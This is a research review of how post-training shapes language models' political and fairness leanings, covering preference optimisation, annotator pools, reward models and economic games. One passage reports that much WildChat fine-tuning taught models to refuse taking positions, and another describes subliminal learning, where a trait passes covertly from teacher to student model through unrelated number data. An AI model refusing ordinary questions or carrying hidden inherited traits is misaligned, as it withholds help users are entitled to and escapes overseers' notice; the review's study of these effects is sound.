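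Even a consistent economic score can combine different principles of distribution. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, and also that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. A person could consistently agree with both if they wanted to meet people's needs on condition that those who can work do so, though Faulborn and colleagues present these as opposite responses caused by the framing.

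Scores near zero seem to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that the Olmo 3 base model already leans the same way as the final chat model. Part of the conflict is explained by sample size, since Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers per statement, enough to detect a slight tilt, while Faulborn and colleagues had at most 90 per statement from each model and discarded many of them. The two findings also concern different things, because a model can lean the same way before and after tuning but much more strongly afterwards, as Potter and colleagues observed. Olmo 3's base model had also seen assistant-style answers in midtraining, so its stances may not come from ordinary web text alone.

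Post-training can move models in different directions on the same social question. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) compares base and tuned models on situations in which a local custom, such as waiting for the host before starting a meal, conflicts with someone's personal preference. After tuning, Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen allowed the preference more often, while DeepSeek and Mistral followed the custom more often. If models treat splitting a bill evenly as a custom, tuning might make some model families more likely to favor an even split and others less likely.

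### Supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation?

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model treats post-training as a single step. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead saved checkpoints throughout post-training. They started with four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with a chat model, mainly GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

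At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions five times each. The questions covered 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, and economic and social policy. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

The study measures change in two ways. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance over a training stage, so a rise in support from 0.30 to 0.45 is a drift of 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps the model takes to get close to the highest or lowest probability it reaches for that stance.

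Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by 0.01 and raised the probability of support by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The early jump may partly reflect the base model learning to answer questions, but the content of the examples must also matter, because both datasets teach a model to answer and they produced different stances.

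However, much of the training on WildChat taught refusal. In a sample of 500 neutral examples, 62% of the responses declined to take a position and 38% discussed both sides. A model that has learned to avoid questions about tax may still divide a bonus as it did before.

The researchers next trained the fine-tuned models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO, a simplified relative of DPO called SimPO, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which uses a separate reward model. They conclude that this stage caused minimal or no drift, but this slightly overstates the result. With UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 0.13.

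Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. To test this, they had Qwen2.5 72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones.

The topic closest to distribution was "progressive economic and social policies". The table shows how training changed the probability of the rewarded stance for two models already fine-tuned on WildChat.

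| Model and method | Change in support when training rewarded support | Change in opposition when training rewarded opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, PPO | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3 3B, DPO | +0.77 | +0.63 |
| Llama 3 3B, SimPO | +0.34 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, PPO | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, DPO | +0.75 | +0.23 |
| Qwen3 4B, SimPO | +0.21 | −0.01 |

Preference optimisation can change a model's economic stance a great deal if the answers in each pair take opposite sides. Opposition was harder to instil than support, especially in Qwen. The researchers attribute this to DPO working best when the fine-tuned model already gives the preferred answer a reasonable probability, so a stance that is rare after fine-tuning gains less.

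They also attribute the differences in results to how the methods work. PPO penalises drift from the fine-tuned model, and SimPO has little effect once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. But they trained DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two, which could by itself produce larger changes. PPO also didn't always preserve the earlier stance. In another set of results from the same experiment, it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, compared with 0.31 for DPO.

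In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can remove a leaning. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' majority answers to Pew questions. Among the answers that matched one party or the other, the share matching Democrats ranged from none to 99% across the copies. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a roughly even mixture, brought every copy back to the middle. DPO on an even mixture changed their leanings little.

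A leaning from supervised fine-tuning can therefore survive training on balanced preference data. In the experiment, models also exaggerated the imbalance in their training data when they answered directly, but stayed close to the data's proportions when they reasoned first. The result of a before-and-after comparison can thus depend on whether the test lets the model reason.

### Predicting people in games

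Post-training also affects how well models predict what people do when money is at stake. Shapira and colleagues compared how well 120 base models and tuned versions from the same developers predicted 10,050 decisions by human players. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value over time, and the model predicted whether the human would accept. In the other multi-round games, players haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or repeatedly chose whether to cooperate.

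The researchers measured how strongly each model's predicted probabilities correlated with people's choices and counted the model with the higher correlation as the winner. They also tested one-shot games and choices between lotteries.

| Setting | Base model predicted better | Tuned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
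| Repeated cooperation and coordination | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The reversal also appeared within the multi-round games. Tuned models beat base models 61 to 32 at predicting first-round bargaining decisions, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. So tuning doesn't simply make models worse at prediction.

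Shapira and colleagues call this pattern a normative bias, in which tuned models are better at predicting what people ought to do than what they actually do. In a long game, people bluff and retaliate for earlier slights, which annotators would rarely reward in an assistant. People's behaviour is closer to the standard theory when they make a single decision.

However, the researchers use "normative" for two different standards. One is behaviour that annotators approve of, such as fairness and cooperation. The other is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Their direct evidence is about the equilibrium, whose average correlation with the models' predictions in the one-shot games was 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which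 an annotator who values fairness is unlikely to reward. These results don't establish that tuned models expect people to share more.

In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), GPT-4 predicted significantly more altruism in six versions of the dictator game than people showed. Without the same test on GPT-4's base model, we can't tell whether tuning caused the error.

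Predicting a choice is also different from making one. A model could predict that people usually give away less than half in dictator games and still give half when it plays, because its own choice depends on how it was trained to act as an assistant. The base models' 213 wins therefore don't mean that they would share money as people do. Base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons in the bargaining and price negotiation games when the prompt told both models to predict what a human would do, so the tuned models weren't losing only because they made their own choices instead of predicting a person's.

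The researchers' explanation of how tuning narrows a model's predictions applies to its choices as well. When training rewards high-scoring answers and penalises drift from the starting model, the theoretical optimum is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here π₀(x) is the probability of answer x before training, π*(x) is its probability afterwards, r(x) is its reward score, and β is the strength of the penalty. A model might divide a bonus evenly half the time and by hours worked the other half. If the even split scores 1 point higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an even split by e², or about 7.4, and the share of even splits rises from 50% to 88%. If the model had started with only 10% even splits, the same training would raise that share to 45%. The same reward scores can therefore produce a clear leaning in one model but not in another that started with a different share of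 even splits.

### Playing games at each stage

The most direct test would have the same model play a dictator game, or divide goods among other people, after every training stage. Very few published studies do this for either task. One difficulty is that a base model may not give the kind of answer the prompt requires. Zhang and colleagues' dictator game prompt, for example, assigns the model a role and requires a single whole number. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also addresses the model as a participant in its dictator game.

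Writing the game as a passage to continue would avoid this problem, but it might lead a base model to predict what a typical player would choose instead of making its own choice. A test with third parties would also need control questions, such as which division has the largest total. Otherwise, a model that couldn't understand the options would seem to have no preference among them.

The closest evidence is *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven model families at three public checkpoints each: the base model, the supervised fine-tuned model, and the model after later preference or reward training. Copies of each checkpoint played seven games with one another for 200 rounds. None was a dictator game, but in one, a player could give up some of its own payoff so that two others gained more in total than it lost.

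The table shows how often the models cooperated when they could see up to 40 past rounds, averaged over four payoff settings.

| Cooperative choice | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to benefit two others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Taking less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteering at a cost to help the group | 76% | 47% | 40% |

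Most of the drop had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Paying nothing is the equilibrium choice in a single round of the first game, so the drop fits the shift towards equilibrium that Shapira and colleagues found. It conflicts with the idea that post-training generally makes models generous.

Part of the apparent loss of generosity may be a change from near-random choices to deliberate ones. The base models paid to benefit others about 54% of the time, whether the total benefit was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times, and choosing at random would give almost the same result. But they weren't choosing at random in every game, since they cooperated far more often than chance in the volunteering game and 87% of the time in a game where a project needed enough contributors to succeed.

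Liu, Du and colleagues also compared games in which the models could see two past rounds with games in which they could see up to 40. Seeing more rounds lowered average cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in models after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points in models after later training. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. As in Value Drifts, most of the change appeared at the supervised stage, although this study measured behaviour in games and Value Drifts measured stated opinions.

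Later training had a different effect when the models made only one decision, as in a typical dictator game. The final checkpoints contributed to the shared pool about 9 percentage points more often than the supervised ones, a difference that disappeared over 200 rounds. But they paid to benefit two others about 2 points less often, which is much smaller than the variation between model families. Even for one-shot choices, the effect of later training on generosity seems to depend on the game.

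## The people and models that write and rate training examples

Post-training uses example answers and choices between answers, both of which come from people or other models. Published evidence only partly supports the explanation that chat models give egalitarian answers because young, educated, left-leaning annotators passed on their own views. Some annotator pools do lean left, and training can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that only a small majority of raters preferred. But many annotators followed instructions that left little room for their own values, few of the examples involved dividing anything, and models now write and rate much of the data.

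### Who the annotators are

The early annotator pools that developers described in detail are small and now dated. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI surveyed 21 of its annotators, who were more likely to be White and American. Its pool looked very different two years later, when Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and 89% had a university degree. The survey did not ask about politics.

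Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which cover helpfulness and harmlessness, also date from 2022. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons, but 28 of them made most. The public version does not record who made which choice, so researchers cannot use it to compare groups of annotators.

Two newer datasets link each choice to the person who made it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models and score the answers from 1 to 100. The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the dataset as a whole skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. The demographic questions cover religion, education and employment, among other things, but not politics.

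Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries, and it does record politics.

| Country | Annotators | Aged 18–34 | Completed higher education | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 51% | 74% | 36% | 20% |
| France | 505 | 45% | 77% | 26% | 16% |
| India | 1,192 | 74% | 82% | 18% | 18% |
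| Italy | 531 | 48% | 75% | 27% | 9% |
| United States | 672 | 42% | 77% | 33% | 17% |

Left-leaning annotators outnumber right-leaning ones by about two to one in the United States and three to one in Italy, although between a quarter and a half of annotators in each country either declined to answer or said they did not think of themselves in these terms. Zhang and colleagues tried to match the annotators to each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, ethnicity and education. Education was the hardest to balance, partly because every annotator had to read instructions in English. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers also published subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but these have about the same political mix as the full pool.

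Annotators for current commercial models are harder to describe. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, reviewed how developers choose and instruct annotators, but the OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind papers he classified date from 2019 to 2022. He found that technical reports often give only partial reasons for these choices, or none. Olmo 3 is much more open, but most of its preference pairs involved no human rater.

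### Personal values and instructions

Annotators may rate according to their own views or try to apply someone else's. Coyne distinguishes three roles for them. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review. They can supply evidence about facts or about what the community thinks. Or they can have authority to decide, because they represent the public.

InstructGPT is a clear case of the first role. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When hiring, they looked for people who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on which answers were better and which text was sensitive. An annotator with an unusual sense of fairness might have failed this test or learned to rate against their own views, so the demographic survey is a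 poor guide to the values in the ratings.

The InstructGPT instructions also dealt with discrimination much more directly than with distributive fairness. Annotators had to mark any answer that denigrated a protected class. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reproduces the list of protected classes, which includes race, religion, sex, age, disability and citizenship, but not income or wealth. The rating form had another box for answers that expressed a moral judgement. While collecting training data, the researchers told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first. If a user asked to split a bonus by hours worked, an annotator who followed that instruction would prefer an answer that did so, even if they thought an equal split was fairer.

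Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom than InstructGPT's had, mostly letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and not selecting them for agreement on these judgements. PRISM gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, and Community Alignment told annotators to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". If annotators' personal values influence how models divide things, the effect should be stronger with these three datasets than with InstructGPT's.

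### How much people disagree

Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in each of the same five countries, using samples that matched the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, the third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

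The researchers focused on two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the distributions were similar across countries. The researchers suspect the countries were similar because the requests were everyday and non-political. Nationality may therefore be a weak predictor of how someone will rate ordinary answers.

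None of this measures disagreement about distribution. The requests were for things such as jokes, travel plans and personal advice, and the closest scale concerns security, which people can value without wanting equal shares. The survey also does not show that left-wing and right-wing raters would split a bonus differently.

Annotators may also disagree about whether a model should reflect their values. Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, while reflecting the person's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Someone who gave that last quality a low score might reward a clear, accurate answer even if it recommended a division they disliked.

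The makeup of the pool can affect the questions as well as the ratings. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues found some significant links between participants' backgrounds and the topics they raised. If few people in a pool have had to share scarce money, they might write few questions about sharing it.

### Ratings that change from one moment to the next

Some ratings may not express a stable preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings. It draws on decades of research in which people answered survey questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

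Annotators sometimes give different scores when they rate the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs of such ratings. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 pairs. Some of those pairs had real differences in meaning, but even when the two prompts were equivalent, the ratings were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

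When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The researchers interpret this gap as a bias towards permissiveness. It could partly be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The analysis also relies on only seven pairs of prompts and 100 annotators.

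Annotators' demographics and ideology explained almost none of the differences in how consistently they rated. Changing the demographic mix of an annotator pool therefore probably would not make its ratings more stable. Random inconsistency would also weaken any real difference between groups' ratings, which makes it harder for the model to learn one group's views on fairness.

Annotators' ratings of ways to divide goods may be especially unstable, since many people have never had to decide whether a bonus should depend on hours, results or need. An annotator without a settled view might choose the answer that is easiest to check or defend, which will often be the equal split. That would make the model lean egalitarian even if few annotators believed in equality. This is only a possibility, since none of the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues describe involved dividing goods.

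### How little of the data concerns sharing

Annotators can directly pass on a view about distribution only if they see answers that involve distribution. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often this happens. Five researchers read 6,501 items from HH-RLHF and labeled each with the main value it expressed. Information seeking and knowledge together made up 68% of the items. The smallest category, justice and the rights of people and animals, had 203 items, or 3.1%.

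Even that figure overstates how much of the data concerns distribution. The category includes equity, but the examples Obi and colleagues print are about buying a slave and hitting a dog. But the audit could also have missed some relevant items, since a question about dividing an inheritance might have been labeled "information seeking".

The researchers then trained a classifier on their labels and applied it to three complete datasets. It assigned the justice label to 1.76% of HH-RLHF (about 3,000 comparisons), 0.04% of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and 0.17% of a set of 52,002 examples that GPT-4 wrote.

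In HH-RLHF, the classifier detected justice in exactly 1.76% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The two versions of a conversation are identical until the last reply, and the classifier processed only the first 128 tokens, so in longer conversations its input was the same for both versions. The equal rates are therefore weak evidence that annotators did not favour answers that appealed to justice.

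Annotators marked only 1.1% of the labelled prompts in the training data for InstructGPT's reward model as asking for a moral judgement. If these ratings gave the model a leaning on distributive fairness, it would mostly have to be a side effect of preferences about other things, such as tone or caution.

### How a narrow majority becomes a firm rule

Suppose that annotators do compare an equal split of a bonus with a split by merit, and 60% prefer the equal one. Reward models usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

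P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If 60% of raters prefer an equal split and 40% prefer the alternative, the reward scores that best fit their ratings differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model would learn the same gap if every rater were undecided and chose the equal split 60% of the time, so we can't tell from the scores whether the raters disagreed.

The next stage can make the preference much stronger. Under the formula given earlier for the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of an equal split by exp(0.41/β), where β is the drift penalty. The table assumes the model initially chooses each division half the time.

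| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Equal splits after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | About 58 | 98% |
| 0.02 | About 640 million | Practically 100% |

Only a penalty of 1 preserves the raters' proportions, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. Real training stops well short of the theoretical optimum, so the last row shows the limit of the effect, not its expected size. Still, a weak penalty pushes the model towards whichever answer slightly more raters prefer. If 60% of raters preferred merit, it would push the model towards merit just as strongly.

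With three or more possible answers, the reward model may not rank the majority's choice first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to each alternative, averaged across the alternatives.

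Suppose the bonus can also be split by financial need, and 60% of the raters rank the equal split first, merit second and need third. The other 40% rank merit first, need second and the equal split third.

| Answer | Preferred to equal split | Preferred to merit | Preferred to need | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Merit | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Need | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

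The merit-based answer gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the equal split to it. Without the need-based answer, the equal split would have got the highest reward. What a model learns about fairness can therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw.

The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot whose users rate whether it should mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point each because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain 20 points each, mentioning the grants produces an average gain of 3.2 points per user. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit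 from comparisons alone.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range is a sign that raters may disagree. They tested it by mixing HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings without labelling which was which. The answers themselves explained only 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. A developer could use the same method to find out whether raters disagree over answers about equal shares.

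### Models as writers and raters

Many developers now replace human raters with a model. UltraFeedback, one of the preference datasets in the Value Drifts experiments, contains answers from several models and GPT-4's judgements of them. If GPT-4 slightly but consistently prefers equal splits, no other raters offset that preference. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, while a group of AI annotators did so about 64% of the time. Those were 2024 models, and we can infer little from agreement with experts about which way either kind of rater leans on fairness.

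Models also write the example answers. Training one model on another's output is a form of distillation. Many of the answers in WildChat and in Olmo 3's data, for example, came from OpenAI's models. Two developers who hired different annotators could still produce models with similar leanings if both trained on answers from the same OpenAI model.

A trait can even pass through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. So a student model might pick up its teacher's fairness leaning even if every discussion of fairness were removed from the teacher's output. But the effect generally required both models to have the same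 starting point, so it can explain similarities within a model family better than similarities between rival companies' models. Ordinary distillation doesn't require a shared starting point, because the student can learn from what the teacher's answers recommend.

Models from different companies express similar values. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, the same requests they gave people in their survey. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The comparison leaves out cases where people chose Llama's default answer, which probably makes people and models look more different than they are.

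As with the political audits, the similarity alone isn't enough to identify its cause. It could come from shared web text, from models learning from one another's answers, or from every developer asking its raters for polite and inclusive answers.

### Do annotators' backgrounds make models egalitarian?

To show that a chat model's fairness leanings depend on who rates its training examples, researchers would first have to find that groups of annotators prefer different ways of dividing resources when the competing answers are equally clear and well written. They would then have to train a separate copy of the same model on each group's ratings, with the same prompts, candidate answers and instructions, and find that the copies divide resources differently.

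Zhang and colleagues ran a similarly structured experiment with a model in place of human groups. GPT-4o rated answers to PRISM's prompts according to one value at a time, and the researchers trained copies of Llama on its choices. They varied the source of the competing answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the 70B model's answers closer to the chosen value after fine-tuning and DPO than before; 50% means no change.

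| Value that GPT-4o rewarded | Ordinary answers from Llama | Ordinary answers from 21 models | Llama's answers when asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Even a rater that consistently applied a single value had little effect when choosing between ordinary answers, because the answers were too alike for its choices to convey much. The same limit applies to human annotators. If every candidate answer recommends an equal split, annotators who favour merit cannot express that preference, and replacing one group of raters with another changes nothing.

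*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares Llama models trained with ratings from an unweighted pool of people with models trained with ratings from a pool weighted to resemble a representative panel. This tests whether a more representative pool matters, but not whether egalitarian raters produce egalitarian models.

Annotator demographics also poorly explain how finished models behave. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick behaved very differently in the dictator game, though they probably shared many annotators. Post-training also generally made models less generous in the cooperation games. An egalitarian annotator pool might still explain models' answers about taxes and welfare, where annotators' political leanings are more relevant.

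Community Alignment would be a practical starting point for a direct test, because it records annotators' politics and has at least ten people's choices on each of 2,582 prompts. But the researchers told the model that wrote the preset prompts to avoid politics and civil rights, and the uses they chose, such as recommendations, writing help and planning, do not include dividing goods. Anyone using the dataset to study distribution would first have to collect ratings of answers that recommend different ways to divide bonuses, rent or scarce medicine.

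## What reward models prefer

Once a developer has trained a reward model on raters' comparisons, researchers can have it score any two answers and see which it scores higher. The answers can be unlike any the raters saw, so this can reveal leanings that would be hard to find in the comparisons. Most of the reward models tested so far score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones, except on taxes. Some of a reward model's leanings come from the language model it was built from, not from the ratings. None of the tests had a reward model score different ways of dividing money or goods.

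### How a reward changes a model's choices

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the theoretical result of preference optimisation as

π_tuned(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and r(x, y) is its reward. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. This is the formula from the earlier sections with β inverted, so β now measures how much the reward counts. β = 5 is equivalent to a drift penalty of 0.2.

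In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred an equal split of a bonus to a split by merit, which produced a reward gap of about 0.405. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of an equal split by exp(5 × 0.405), or about 7.6.

| Equal splits before training | Odds before | Odds after | Equal splits after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 50% | 1 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 90% | 9 | 68 | 99% |

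For the first model in the table to reach 88%, the reward gap would have to be about 0.84, which corresponds to 70% of raters, rather than 60%, preferring the equal split.

In practice, π_base is the model that the developer starts preference optimisation with, which has usually been through supervised fine-tuning. Any leaning it picked up from the example answers in fine-tuning would then be part of the starting point. A reward model's preferences show the direction in which training pushes the chat model, but they are not enough to predict how the finished model will divide a bonus.

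### Political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, ran the first direct test of reward models' political leanings. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair gave a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic, in similar style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement presents a universal basic income as a remedy for income inequality, and the right-leaning one objects that it discourages work.

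In one study, three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average than right-leaning ones. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the three also differed in their data and training methods, so size may not be the reason.

Ordinary ratings mix helpfulness, politeness, accuracy and much else. To isolate accuracy, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each of four collections of facts, which covered encyclopedia entries, science, common misconceptions and simple facts written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements still scored higher on average, and the larger models usually leaned further left. The 12 results are not independent, because every model came from the same family and had the same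 pretraining text.

The lean varied a lot by topic. The table shows how much higher right-leaning statements scored than left-leaning ones, so a negative number means a left lean. Each figure is the sum of the topic's own effect and the general political effect in the researchers' regression. The two columns use different scales, so they can't be compared.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Reward models trained only on facts |
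|---|---|---|
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Income inequality | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |

Fulay and colleagues' results table has no row for welfare, and the closest topics are healthcare and income inequality. Ordinary reward models leaned left on both, as well as on wages and unions. On taxes, Fulay and colleagues report that both ordinary reward models and those trained on facts preferred the right-leaning side. For the ordinary models, the published standard errors imply a margin of roughly ±0.23, so they may have no lean on taxes. The right lean is clearer in the models trained on facts, though very small. Those models had no detectable lean on the minimum wage or healthcare.

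These reward models favoured the left on inequality but not on tax. That does not fit a general preference for equality, because someone who wants to reduce income inequality would usually accept higher taxes on the rich. OpenAI's chat model, however, endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy in the Washington Post's test. If its reward model resembled these, the endorsement must have come from something other than the reward model.

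One untested explanation is that ordinary reward models respond to tone. Several of the right-leaning statements that Fulay and colleagues print oppose something, such as subsidies for clean energy or spending on public transport, while their left-leaning counterparts offer a benefit. If raters prefer constructive answers, a reward model trained on their ratings would score the left-leaning side higher. On taxes, however, the right-leaning side often offers a benefit, namely a tax cut.

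Tone in raters' preferences can't explain the lean in models trained only on facts, because those models weren't trained on the ratings. Political content in the facts is also an unlikely cause. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. If the lean arose because left-leaning statements contain more true claims, it should be largest on the most factual disputes, but in these models it was more than three times as large on unions as on climate change.

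The facts might also share a style with left-leaning statements. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", for example, a reward model could learn to penalise both. The researchers trained a simple classifier on sequences of up to three words to see whether it would show the same lean. It did for the facts written by language models, but its results on the other three collections were not clearly related to the reward models' results. A classifier this simple would miss subtler features of style.

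The remaining possible source of the lean is the base model. Ceron and colleagues classified a sample of Pythia's pretraining text and found more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. A reward model built from Pythia could keep associations that Pythia learned from this text. Fulay and colleagues did not identify the source. Identifying it requires training reward models from different base models on the same data.

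### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model to produce a score. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading public reward models, six built from Llama 3 models and four from Gemma 2 models. They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each prompt, they had the reward models score hundreds of words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to classify language by the values it expresses.

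One dictionary separates words about agency, meaning individual achievement, from words about communion, meaning relationships with others. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love" and "friends" higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring words included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency.

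The second dictionary has a category for fairness. Llama-based models ranked fairness words higher than Gemma-based ones did when asked for the best thing, but the difference was not statistically significant when they were asked for the worst. The evidence for a difference between the two families is therefore weaker for fairness than for agency and communion. The category also includes reciprocity, and a high score for a word like "fairness" doesn't show whether the reward model would favour equal shares or pay that matches effort.

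The ten models came from several developers, and most of the Gemma-based ones were much larger than the Llama-based ones. To remove these differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' agency and communion scores was widest at the start of training, narrowed during roughly the first third, then levelled off without closing.

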